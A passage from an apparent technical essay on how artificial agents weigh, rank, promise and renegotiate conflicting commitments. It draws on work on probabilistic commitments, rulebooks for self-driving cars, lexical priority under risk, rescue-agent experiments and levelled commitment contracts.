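The step size η is a small positive number. λ rises while violations exceed the limit, which increases their penalty, and falls when violations drop below it.

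Suppose the agent with four commitments faces the same ten hours every week, and its principal allows it to break A in at most half of the weeks. Starting with B earns 14.4 but breaks A, while doing A and D earns 14. When the multiplier λ is below 0.4, the agent breaks A every week, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 0.4, the agent keeps A every week, so λ falls. λ therefore stays near 0.4, and the agent can meet the limit by choosing each plan half the time, for an average of 14.2.

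This amounts to raising A's weight from 10 to 10.4. The principal specifies how often the agent may break A, and the algorithm calculates the weight. At exactly 10.4 the two plans tie, so the agent also needs a rule for alternating between them or choosing at random.

A limit on the average number of violations still allows many violations in a single run. If the limit is one expected violation per run, a policy could have none in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 in the other. If that would be a disaster, the principal needs a limit on the probability of a bad run, or a hard constraint.

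Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use constraints on probabilities. A designer might require that, with probability at least 0.5, the agent eventually reaches its goal while avoiding a pit. Their algorithm searches the policies that meet this requirement for one with a higher reward, but it can settle on a policy that is only better than similar ones. They note that the threshold need not be arbitrary, since engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of a system's parts.

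None of this helps if the limits conflict. Suppose all four creditors insist that the agent keep its commitment to them in at least 60% of weeks, and B always takes five hours, as in the original example. The agent would need an average of 0.6 × 20 = 12 hours a week, but it has only ten. So no policy meets all four limits, and at least one multiplier would keep rising forever. The most the agent can offer everybody equally is 50%, by doing A and D in half the weeks and B and C in the other half. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms for later work.

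### Promising a probability

An agent that can't guarantee a result could promise a probability instead. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*, define a probabilistic commitment by a condition, a deadline T and a probability p. The agent must follow a policy π for which

Pr(the condition holds by time T | the starting state, π) ≥ p.

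The Singh in this group is Satinder Singh, who is unrelated to the Singh who defined commitments in 1999. Under the 1999 definition, whether a courier has kept a commitment depends only on whether the parcel arrives. Under this group's definition, a courier who promised a 90% chance of arriving on time, and took a route that offered that chance, has kept the commitment even if the parcel is late. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a surgeon, who can promise to follow good practice but can't promise that the operation will work.

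The agent has full control over whether it keeps the commitment, but the creditor can't tell from one late parcel whether the courier acted in good faith. To find out, the creditor would have to inspect the courier's plan or watch many deliveries.

The promise must also restrict what the agent does. Otherwise, the agent could report the probability that its current plan produces and then change the plan at any time. Zhang and colleagues compared such a forecast with a binding promise in a simulated maze. A helper can close a door to stop a wind that blocks its partner, but going to the door may reduce the helper's own reward. The helper learns by how much only after it has taken a step towards the door.

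| What the helper does | Helper's reward | Partner's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues its own reward and forecasts a 1/3 chance of closing the door | 9.17 | 4.33 | 13.50 |
| Promises a probability of at least 0.6 | 9.06 | 6.84 | 15.90 |
| Promises a probability of at least 0.7 | 8.62 | 7.79 | 16.41 |
| Promises a probability of at least 0.8 | 7.38 | 8.73 | 16.11 |
| Always closes the door | 4.90 | 10.61 | 15.51 |

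The total was highest at 0.7. (Zhang and colleagues print 15.61 as the total for 0.8, but the two rewards add up to 16.11.) With a promise of 0.7, the helper could stay away from the door in some of the cases where closing it would lose the most reward, and its partner could still rely on it most of the time.

### Changing plans without breaking the promise

A promise can become a burden when the agent learns something about its rewards. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) gives the example of a robot that can go to a switch to open a gate for a person. There is a 50% chance that a crowd will gather near the switch, and the robot finds out after its first step. Going to the switch earns the robot 1.01 if there is no crowd and −5.01 if there is. If it sees the crowd and goes somewhere safe instead, it gets −0.81. A robot that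 has promised to open the gate with certainty must go to the switch even if it sees a crowd, which leaves it 4.20 worse off than going somewhere safe.

The robot would have done better to promise less. Suppose the open gate is worth 3 to the person. If the robot always opens it, the robot's average reward is −2 and the total for both is 1. (Durfee and Singh give the robot's average as −3, but their own two cases average to −2.) If the robot promises to open the gate with probability 0.5, and opens it only when there is no crowd, its average reward is 0.10. The person gains at most 1.5, for a total of up to 1.60. She may gain less, because with only an even chance of an open gate she might take a detour anyway. The weaker promise gives a higher total if it is worth more than 0.90 to her.

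Promising less can be useful even when the agent could deliver more. In another version, the switch works 70% of the time, so two tries open the gate with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. But with one of Durfee and Singh's replanning methods, the robot and the person did best together when the robot promised a probability of only about 0.75. The lower promise left the robot with more plans to choose from if the crowd appeared.

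Once an agent has made its promise, it needs a rule for when it can change plans. Suppose our agent has promised C's creditor a probability of 0.8, intending to start with B and go on to C if B takes five hours. B does take five hours, but the agent then discovers that C is worth only 3 to it, less than D. Can it switch to D?

Zhang and colleagues require the new plan to give the creditor at least as good a chance as the old plan would have given from this point. Once B had taken five hours, the old plan was certain to finish C, so the agent must still do C. If B had taken seven hours, the old plan would have given C no chance, and the agent could have used its last three hours for anything. Over both cases, the creditor's chance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, as promised.

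Two simpler rules don't work. One is to restore the original 0.8 chance of C from wherever the agent finds itself, which is impossible after seven hours on B. The other is to require only that the new plan add up to 0.8 when judged from the start, which lets the agent count choices it never has to make. If it finishes B on time, it can claim that it would have dropped B to do C if B had run late. It can then do C only 75% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. If B does run late, it can instead claim that it would have done C if B had been on time. C's real chance is then only 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found that dishonest agents could exploit this kind of loophole in an earlier version of their method.

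The creditor still bears some risk, because the probability is an average over what the agent believed when it made the promise. In another test, an agent promises to reach an exit with probability 0.5, in a maze that is equally likely to be empty, contain food or contain fire. It leaves if the maze is empty or contains fire, so it reaches the exit with probability 2/3, more than it promised. If there is food, it stays to collect the reward, so a creditor who faces that maze is always let down. If the agent has no sensible starting probabilities, it may have to compare plans by their worst possible regret instead.

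What the agent owes is less clear if it learns that its actions are less effective than it thought, for example because the switch rarely works. Durfee and Singh left this case open in 2015. Under the 2020 rule, the agent must give the creditor at least the chance that the old plan would give under its new beliefs, but it doesn't have to make up any shortfall from the original promise. The agent can therefore keep its commitment while the creditor gets much less than expected.

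Planning for everything the agent might learn takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets of beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated rover that had to examine four rocks, sample the valuable ones and leave the area within 15 steps. The best possible reward was about 1.5. When the rover planned once, allowing for what it might learn in the first four steps, it earned 0.9, and with five steps the program ran out of memory. When it looked only two steps ahead but replanned every two steps, it earned about 1.3 and took less computation.

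### Deciding what to promise

The agent also has to choose p. Suppose that C's weight of 7 covers only what the agent gains from keeping C. Promising C's creditor any probability up to 0.8 doesn't lower the agent's expected value, because its best plan, worth 14.4, already keeps C with probability 0.8. To promise certainty, the agent could do C first and then try B, which is worth 7 + 0.8 × 8 = 13.4. As p rises from 0.8 to 1, the agent's expected value falls linearly from 14.4 to 13.4.

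Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2021), in *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments*, prove that the promising agent's value, plotted against the promised probability p, is made of straight segments that never rise and that slope down more steeply as p increases. The creditor's value rises with p, and rises faster at higher p, because a weak promise may not be worth planning around. The sum of the two values is therefore always highest at an end of one of the promising agent's segments. Here the only such points worth considering are p = 0.8 and p = 1, and the agent should promise certainty if the extra reliability adds more than 1 to the creditor's value.

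The agent may not know how much the creditor values reliability, so Zhang and colleagues have it offer the creditor a short menu of deadlines and probabilities, with the agent's own expected value for each option. The creditor adds its own value and picks the option with the highest total. They tested this in a simulated restaurant where a chef promises a waiter a chopped tomato. The chef also has to watch a pot, and the waiter has a customer to look after.

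Zhang and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 is the value when the chef makes no promise and 100 is the value reached by a single planner that sees the whole restaurant. A menu of two options scored 99.6, while a randomly chosen promise scored 14.5. Checking only the corners also saved work, since each deadline had about five corners, compared with 28 probabilities on a fine grid. But the method relies on the waiter caring about the chef's pot as much as its own customer, because a selfish waiter would choose whichever promise suited it best.

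Agents can also ask about the constraints themselves. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (by Zhang, Durfee and Singh; a different Zhang) studies an agent that can't find a plan whose side effects it knows to be acceptable. The agent asks the user about as few other side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

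## Should some obligations be exempt from trade-offs?

When an agent chooses by adding up the weights of its obligations, enough small gains can justify breaking any of them. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot vacuum cleaner, keeping people from injury has a weight of 40,000 and not interrupting them has a weight of 5. If letting one person get hurt would spare others 8,001 immediate interruptions, then by these weights the robot should let it happen, because 8,001 × 5 = 40,005. A designer who finds this unacceptable could raise the weight on injury, but some larger number of interruptions would still outweigh it.

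The alternative to trade-offs is strict priority, in which no amount of a lower-ranked obligation can outweigh a higher-ranked one. Researchers also call this lexicographic priority, because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Suppose the agent with ten hours ranks its four commitments in the order A, B, C, D. It then keeps A and D, whereas adding up the weights led it to keep B and C. The ranking doesn't take into account the size of the weights. The agent would still keep A and D if B and C each had a weight of 9.9, even though keeping B and C would then be worth 19.8, compared with 14 for A and D.

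A top-ranked obligation differs slightly from a hard constraint, because if every plan breaks the obligation, the agent can still choose the plan that breaks it least.

### The case for strict priority

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns every possible course of events a number for how badly the rule is broken. For a speed limit, the number might be how long the car was over the limit. For a rule against hitting people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision will still slow down as much as it can.

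Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle but could avoid it by crossing a double line into an empty lane. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the car should cross. The designer doesn't have to decide how many illegal crossings are as bad as one collision, which few people could do confidently.

Strict priority also limits the harm that mistakes in the lower rules can do. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some details from data, such as how much space local drivers leave around obstacles. They argue that if the safety rules stay at the top, even deliberately corrupted data can't compromise safety. In a weighted sum, a badly learned weight could make comfort count for more than avoiding a collision. This is probably the best argument for strict priority, but a lower rule can still cause any kind of harm that the top rules don't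 measure.

The ranking of rules can also be wrong. In another of their examples, a car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle, and only the second collision would be its fault. A rulebook that ranks at-fault collisions above other collisions makes the car stay in its lane. The car would stay there even if that meant a deadly crash and swerving meant a scrape, because the higher rule takes priority no matter how much harm results under the lower one.

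The right ranking can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests built on rulebooks, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may need to drive against traffic. For that vehicle, making progress should rank above some traffic rules. A designer who wants strict priority therefore has to specify when each ranking applies.

### Imitating a ranking with weights

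If an agent can only keep or break each commitment, a designer can reproduce any ranking with weights by making each weight larger than the sum of the weights below it. For the four commitments, the weights could be 8, 4, 2 and 1. A and D are then worth 9 together, and B and C are worth 6, so adding up the weights gives the same choice as the ranking.

With twenty commitments, the top weight has to be at least 524,288, and with fifty, more than 500 trillion. If only A needs protection, the designer can raise its weight to 20 and leave the others at 8, 7 and 4, which add up to 19.

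*A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) uses this method to schedule repair crews. The best schedule completes the most hours of work and, if several tie, has the lowest travel costs. The program multiplies the completed hours by a number M, large enough that no saving on travel can make up for less completed work. M should be as small as possible while still enforcing this ranking, which makes sense because solvers can make rounding errors when some weights are very large.

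Weights can fail to imitate a strict ranking when an agent can break an obligation by any amount, however small. Suppose the agent loses W points for each hour it is late for obligation A, but can gain 1 point from a less important job by being slightly late. If W is 1,000, it will accept any delay shorter than 3.6 seconds, because the penalty is less than 1 point. A larger W shortens the acceptable delay but never eliminates it. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) proves that, for continuous costs, no choice of weights guarantees the plan that a strict ranking would select.

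*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) lists special cases in which equivalent weights do exist, including some linear problems and problems where each objective is simply met or not met. For linear programs, *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) uses weights that grow by a constant factor from each level to the next. This works because a linear program that has a best plan always has one at a corner of the set of possible plans. There are only finitely many corners, so two of them can't differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In practice, a designer may not care about a delay of 3.6 seconds, but the difference between a true ranking and weights that imitate it matters more when the agent is unsure what will happen.

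### Small chances of breaking the top obligation

Suppose the agent has to do D before A, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that A will take eight hours instead of seven, in which case the agent won't finish both. An agent that gives A strict priority must give up D and leave its spare hours unused just to avoid that risk. With the original weights, the risk reduces expected value by 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001, while D adds 4, so the agent should do both.

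Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this is a problem for any theory that lets one kind of reason always override another. He considers three ways to deal with an action that might break an absolute duty:

- The agent must avoid the action if there is any chance at all of breaking the duty. But almost every action has some chance of breaking a promise that the agent has forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid nearly everything.
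- The duty is absolute only when the agent is certain that the action would break it. But agents are almost never certain, so the duty would hardly ever apply.
- The duty is absolute only when the chance of breaking it is above some threshold.

The usual fix is to ignore risks below a threshold, but this leads to a paradox. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and two profitable jobs each carry an independent 6% chance of breaking the top obligation. Judged separately, each job is allowed, but accepting both is not, because the chance of at least one breach is then 1 − 0.94² = 11.64%. Huemer finds it implausible that an agent could be right to do each of two things, whether or not it does the other, but wrong to do both.

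The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith to illustrate a difficulty with judging each action separately. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. He may shoot a skier who is doing it deliberately but not one who is unaware of the danger, and he can't tell which they are. If he judges each shot separately, the risk of killing an unaware skier may fall below the threshold both times. If he could hit both skiers with one bullet, the risk from that single shot would be above it. Whether he may shoot them would then depend on the number of bullets, which is hard to believe.

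Another reply sets a separate limit on the risk to each person, which permits shooting both skiers because neither faces too high a chance of being wrongly killed. But Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war and save many more lives by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier could instead destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians. If the limit is 10% per person, he may not shoot the man, but he may destroy the city because each civilian faced only a 10% risk.

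An artificial agent could instead treat risk as a budget, like its hours. It might be allowed a total risk of 10% a month, with each job using up part of it. The agent could then take one of the two jobs but would have to refuse the other. Huemer objects that such limits depend on an arbitrary choice of which actions to count together. In his example, a jury that had already taken a risk in an earlier trial would need stronger evidence to convict in the next one. A company with a thousand agents would likewise have to choose between a monthly limit for each agent and one for the whole company, and the same limit allows far more breaches if it applies to each agent separately.

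### What happens on either side of a threshold

Engineers use thresholds despite this paradox. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adds a measure of risk ρ and a threshold γ to each rule in a rulebook. The score for a rule is

the larger of 0 and ρ − γ.

Every plan with a risk at or below γ scores 0 under that rule, so the car uses the lower-ranked rules to choose between them. If no plan meets the threshold, the car chooses the plan with the least risk. The designer can measure risk differently for each rule, for example by the average outcome, the worst outcome, or the average of the worst 10% of outcomes.

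Suppose the designer accepts a collision risk of up to 1 in 1,000 per journey and ranks travel time second.

| Route | Collisions per 1,000 journeys | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 15 |

Under strict priority with no threshold, the car takes route 1. With the threshold, it takes route 2, which saves one minute but adds 0.7 collisions per 1,000 journeys. It rejects route 3, which would save another 14 minutes and add only 0.2 more collisions per 1,000. If saving one minute is worth the first increase in risk, saving 14 more must be worth the second, smaller increase. A threshold can therefore rule out a much better trade than the one it allows.

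*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm for applying these rules when the car can find out how risky a policy is only by testing it, for instance in simulation. The algorithm works down the ranking and discards groups of policies that it can prove are not among the best. If it runs out of time, it reports how far its answer might be from the best one. In a simulated test, a car merged onto a highway under rules about avoiding collisions, not forcing the car behind to brake, leaving enough distance and keeping the ride comfortable. The algorithm judges each policy as a whole, so it can avoid the paradox within one merge, but the risk limit applies to each merge separately. If the limit allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision per merge, 10,000 merges could produce about ten collisions.

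### The case for weighing everything

Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give every obligation a finite weight. If breaking an obligation for certain counts W against an action, then a probability p of breaking it should count p × W. Suppose the top obligation has a weight of 100, and each of the two risky jobs is worth 8. Each job has an expected penalty of 0.06 × 100 = 6, so each is worth taking. Together they are worth 16 and have an expected penalty of 12 (counting every breach), so the pair is worth taking too, and the paradox disappears.

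An obligation can still be very hard to outweigh under this approach. Huemer says that justice and individual rights could have so much weight that only extreme circumstances would override them. He counts Ross's theory as an example, since Ross held that a sufficiently pressing duty could override any other.

A large enough weight on A can nearly imitate a ranking that puts A first. Suppose A has a weight of W and the weights of the other commitments, B, C and D, add up to 19. The agent can never gain more than 19 by risking A, so it will never accept more than a 19/W chance of breaking it. If its principal tolerates at most a 1% chance, W should be 1,900. The agent will then never choose an action that is certain to break A, but it will accept a one-in-a-million risk of breaking A for even a small gain.

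This depends on the other commitments having a limited total value. If the agent took on new commitments worth another 19, it could accept up to a 2% chance of breaking A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal in moral philosophy that sets the limit in advance. For example, the value of saving lives might approach 100 but never exceed it, however many an action saves, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. It would then always be wrong to do something certain to kill an innocent person, but a risk of up to 10% could be acceptable to save enough people. The drawback is that once an action saves many people, saving more adds almost no value.

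Weighted sums have another limit that better weights can't fix. Suppose an agent owes work to two customers, and we score each customer's result from 0 to 10. The agent can give both a mediocre result, (4, 4), or serve one perfectly and the other not at all, (10, 0) or (0, 10). With weights w₁ and w₂, the first option scores 4(w₁ + w₂). The better of the other two scores 10 times the larger weight, which is at least 5(w₁ + w₂). So a weighted sum never picks (4, 4), even though neither alternative is better for both customers.

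Strict priority doesn't select (4, 4) either, because whichever customer ranks first gets 10. An agent would choose (4, 4) if it maximized the worst-off customer's result, or if it added the square roots of the results, since √4 + √4 = 4 and √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16. The fault therefore comes from using a linear sum, and an agent can avoid it while still weighing one customer against the other. The fault also matters less when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Alternating between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each customer an average of 5, which is better than 4 unless a result of 0 would do a customer lasting harm.

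### Priority levels with weights inside them

A mixed scheme gives a few obligations strict priority and weighs the rest against each other. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), each rule has a weight and a priority level. The agent adds up the weighted violations within each level, but no improvement at a lower level can justify a violation at a higher one.

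Their example is a robot that goes shopping for somebody who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford only one but could steal the other. One rule forbids leaving with anything unpaid for, and another requires the robot to leave with as many items as possible. If both rules were at the same level and had equal weights, stealing the watch and leaving without it would count as equally bad. The scheme puts the rule against stealing at a higher level, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch. It still wouldn't steal if the shop had a hundred things the person wanted.

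If its rules are ranked in levels, the robot can explain its choice by naming the more important rule that it would have broken. With weights alone, it would have to explain why the numbers came out as they did. The explanation by levels is more useful because the person learns from it that the robot would not have stolen, however long the shopping list was.

In the example with four commitments, suppose the agent puts A in the upper level and B, C and D in the lower one with their original weights. It keeps A and then D. If A, B and C had been smaller jobs that left room for a choice, the weights would have decided between the remaining commitments. A mixed scheme therefore avoids the huge weights needed to imitate a full ranking, and the designer can reserve strict priority for obligations that should override everything else. But it still has the problem with small risks between levels,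 so the upper levels usually need thresholds.

In a rulebook, the designer can also give two rules the same rank and combine them using positive weights, or leave them unranked relative to each other. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that finds an obstacle in its lane. It can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to go around, on a shorter or a longer path. Not getting stuck is the top rule and taking a short path is the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance come between them, with neither ranked above the other.

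This rules out stopping and favors the shorter way around over the longer one, but it doesn't settle whether the car should squeeze past or go around. The car squeezes past if the developer ranks staying in the lane above keeping its distance, and goes around if the developer ranks them the other way. A regulator could therefore set the order for the most important rules and leave the other choices to developers.

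An agent can also take its priorities from general policies. Joyce mentions three from earlier research, which favour the rule from the higher authority, the newer rule, and the more specific rule. A rule to eat asparagus with your fingers, for instance, overrides a general rule against eating with your fingers. These policies can conflict, for example when an older rule is more specific than a newer one, so somebody still has to decide which policy comes first. Joyce's program colours the rules so that no two clashing rules share a colour, then compares the colour groups to find the most important rules it can keep together. One version lets a rule partly give way, so Andy, the shop worker, might still have to answer the phone except when he is serving somebody.

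*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that learns its priorities one case at a time. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. A person in the water gives it a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge gives it a reason not to push past. If it can't respect both reasons, it follows whichever has priority. When it gets a case wrong, a "moral judge", which could be a group of people affected by the agent, corrects it. The agent then adds a new reason or priority.

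An agent that has learned to put rescue first may push somebody off the bridge to reach a person in the water. Dargasz considers this arguably justified, but the priority alone doesn't reflect how likely the rescue is to succeed. The agent would rank its reasons the same way even if it had a 1% chance of saving the person in the water and was almost certain to drown the person on the bridge. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a criticism of the approach.

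### A test with rescue agents

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five ways for an agent to handle an assigned task that conflicts with other obligations. The agent drives a rescue vehicle on a 20 × 20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, and a user assigns it one victim to rescue. To save any victim, it must reach them within 45 time units. It can carry two people at once to a safe place. Entering a hazard zone breaks a rule.

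Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,000 random maps under two conditions. In the first, each step into a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the second, it took one unit but still counted as breaking the rule. The table gives the share of assigned rescues each agent completed in the second condition.

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
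|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 0.633 |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.811 |

When hazards slowed the agents down, the amoral agent completed 72.6% of its assigned rescues because it lost time driving through the hazards. The deontic agent completed 81.3% and the dutiful agent 81.2%, while the utilitarian agent had the lowest completion rate of the five. The dutiful agent rescued the most people on average.

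The rule against hazards can prevent rescues. Without the time penalty, the amoral agent completed every assigned rescue, while the deontic agent failed in 189 of the 1,000 cases. An agent that weighed the rule against a life would presumably have entered the hazard zones in many of those 189 cases. But part of the difference may come from the deontic agent's design, since it avoids hazards by changing only its next step and doesn't plan a new route.

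Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also take the results to show the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning. The agents that stop for other victims use this formula:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Whenever the utilitarian agent comes within five cells of another victim, it compares U now with U just after picking that person up. Suppose the person is five steps away and there are no hazards. The pickup adds 50 to U and the time taken subtracts 5, so U rises by 45 and the agent makes the detour. If the detour causes the assigned victim to die ten steps later, the formula would subtract 100 for that death, but the agent doesn't look far enough ahead to count it.

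The utilitarian-deontic agent makes the same short-sighted comparison. Without the time penalty, it rescued 1.361 people on average, compared with 1.540 for the dutiful agent. At 100 points per rescue, the dutiful agent's missions were worth about 18 points more, before deductions for deaths and time. So the agent meant to maximise U probably achieved less of it than an agent that refused some of the same detours. This suggests that the main fault was poor planning rather than weighing the obligations.

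The formula also values the assigned victim no more than anyone else, so an agent that follows it has no reason to favour the user's request. The dutiful agent prioritises its assignment, but it also checks before each detour whether it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and it makes at most one detour per mission. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of keeping a commitment from the effect of looking ahead.

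A fairer test would include an agent that plans the whole mission and gives the assigned rescue some extra weight. It would turn down most of the detours that the dutiful agent does. But if abandoning the assigned victim would let the agent save two others, the dutiful agent would always refuse, while the weighing agent would abandon the victim if the extra weight was less than the value of the additional life.

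## How can an agent be released from a commitment or pay for breaking it?

The methods described so far let an agent either keep a commitment or break it, but the creditor may be willing to change it. An agent that has promised 20 hours of work and has only 10 hours available should ask what its creditors would accept before it decides which commitments to break.

### Who can end a commitment

After a debtor creates a commitment, Singh allows five further operations on it. The context group is the organisation whose rules apply.

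| Operation | Effect | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge | Brings about what the debtor promised | Debtor |
| Cancel | Revokes the commitment | Debtor, within the group's rules |
| Release | Lets the debtor off | Creditor or context group |
| Delegate | Replaces the debtor | New debtor or context group |
| Assign | Replaces the creditor | Present creditor (if authorised) or context group |

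Singh argues that commitments would be pointless if the agents bound by them could cancel them at will, but that agents also need some flexibility. He proposes that the group set a policy on cancelling. The policy might, for example, let an agent cancel one commitment only if it also cancels a related one.

Whether a cancellation violates a commitment also depends on its timing. According to Telang and colleagues, a merchant who owes goods only once the customer has paid can cancel before the payment without violating the commitment, but not afterwards. An agent with too much to do should therefore first consider cancelling commitments whose conditions the other side hasn't yet met.

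Delegating requires somebody else to take on the work, and it may not end the agent's responsibility. In the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), Singh keeps the original debtor ultimately responsible. Suppose the agent with ten hours and four commitments could delegate A to a provider that fails 10% of the time. It would still do B and C and break D, so its expected loss would be 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 5, compared with 14 if it broke both A and D.

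In a renegotiation, the creditor releases the agent from the old commitment and the agent usually makes a new one, such as finishing the job a day later. The creditor has agreed, so nothing is violated. To decide whom to ask, the agent can calculate how much each release would reduce its losses:

| Released from | Best plan afterwards | Weight still broken | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 4 | 10 |
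| B | A and D | 7 | 7 |
| C | A and D | 8 | 6 |
| D | B and C | 10 | 4 |

The agent should first try to renegotiate with A's creditor. If the weights are in money and a day's delay would cost that creditor only 1, any payment between 1 and 10 would leave both sides better off. But if the creditor would get nothing after a breach, the agent could threaten to breach and be released for almost nothing. The terms of a renegotiation therefore depend on what the agent would owe for a breach.

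### Levelled commitment contracts

In a levelled commitment contract, either side may withdraw by paying the other a penalty they agreed on when they made the contract. A higher penalty means a stronger commitment. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) shows that such a contract can make a deal possible when no fully binding contract would suit both sides.

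In their example, a customer needs one job done and a supplier can do only one job. Each may get a better offer elsewhere. The customer's lowest outside offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the supplier's highest outside offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the customer expects to pay 50 and the supplier expects to earn 55. They can't agree on a binding price, because the customer won't pay more than 50 and the supplier won't accept less than 55.

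Suppose instead that they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if the customer withdraws and 20 if the supplier does. The supplier decides first, and neither knows the other's outside offer. If the supplier stays, the customer will withdraw whenever it can get the job done elsewhere for less than 52.5 − 30 = 22.5. The probability of this is 22.5%.

It might seem that the supplier should withdraw whenever its outside offer, x, is above 52.5 + 20 = 72.5. But if it waits and the customer withdraws, the supplier can take the outside offer and also collect 30. It should therefore withdraw only if

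x − 20 > 0.225 × (x + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

which means that x must be above about 87. Even with this waiting, the contract benefits both sides on average. The customer pays about 45.8 instead of 50, and the supplier earns about 61.7 instead of 55.

Individual cases can turn out differently:

| Supplier's outside offer | Customer's outside price | What the supplier does | Result if it stays | Result if it withdraws |
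|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | Withdraws | Earns 52.5, customer pays 52.5 | Earns 70, customer pays 40 |
| 80 | 60 | Stays | Earns 52.5, customer pays 52.5 | Earns 60, customer pays 40 |
| 90 | 100 | Withdraws | Earns 52.5, customer pays 52.5 | Earns 70, customer pays 80 |

With offers of 90 and 60, withdrawal benefits both sides. With offers of 80 and 60, withdrawing would also benefit both, but the supplier stays, hoping the customer will withdraw first. With offers of 90 and 100, the supplier gains 17.5 by withdrawing but the customer loses 27.5, a combined loss of 10.

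If both sides must decide at the same moment whether to withdraw, each has a reason to hold back. Sandholm and Lesser calculate the effect for penalties of 26.25 for the customer and 30 for the supplier, where both pay if both withdraw. The customer then withdraws only for an outside price below 20.50 instead of 26.25, and the supplier only for an outside offer above 90.24 instead of 82.50.

A contract could instead list every event that would change what each side owes. Sandholm and Lesser object that there may be too many events to list, and that if only one party can observe an event, that party may lie about it. With a penalty, nobody has to prove why they are withdrawing. An agent can also accept jobs without first checking that it could do them all, because it can later pay to drop some. Sandholm and Lesser suggest raising the penalty over time, so that agents don't keep withdrawing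 and signing up again.

The calculation assumes that each side knows the odds of the other's outside offers and cares only about its average result. A customer who would go out of business after one failed delivery needs more protection than a gain on average provides.

### Breaking a promise and paying for the loss

A fixed penalty can be too low or too high for the loss that occurs. If the agent instead had to compensate the creditor in full, it would break a commitment only when its gain exceeded the creditor's loss. Economists and lawyers call this efficient breach. In the case with offers of 90 and 100, the supplier would gain 37.5 from a breach before paying compensation, but the customer would lose 47.5, so the supplier would do the job. With offers of 80 and 60, the supplier would gain 27.5 and the customer would lose 7.5. The supplier could pay the 7.5, keep 20 and leave the customer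 no worse off.

Compensation works only if money can make up for the loss and the agent knows how large the loss is. No payment compensates a patient who dies because a medicine came late. Even for ordinary losses, an agent that values a creditor's loss at 20 when it is 50 will break the promise for a gain of 30 and make the two of them 20 worse off in total. Designers could exclude promises like the medical one from the rule and let creditors state their losses in advance, but a creditor who expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate.

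People also rely on promises. A customer may have turned down other suppliers, and full compensation should cover the resulting loss, because it leaves the customer as well off as if the supplier had kept its word. It doesn't cover the losses of other people, such as guests who travel to a wedding where the caterer fails to appear. The agent could include those losses in its calculation, if it knows about them, and reduce them by giving notice early.

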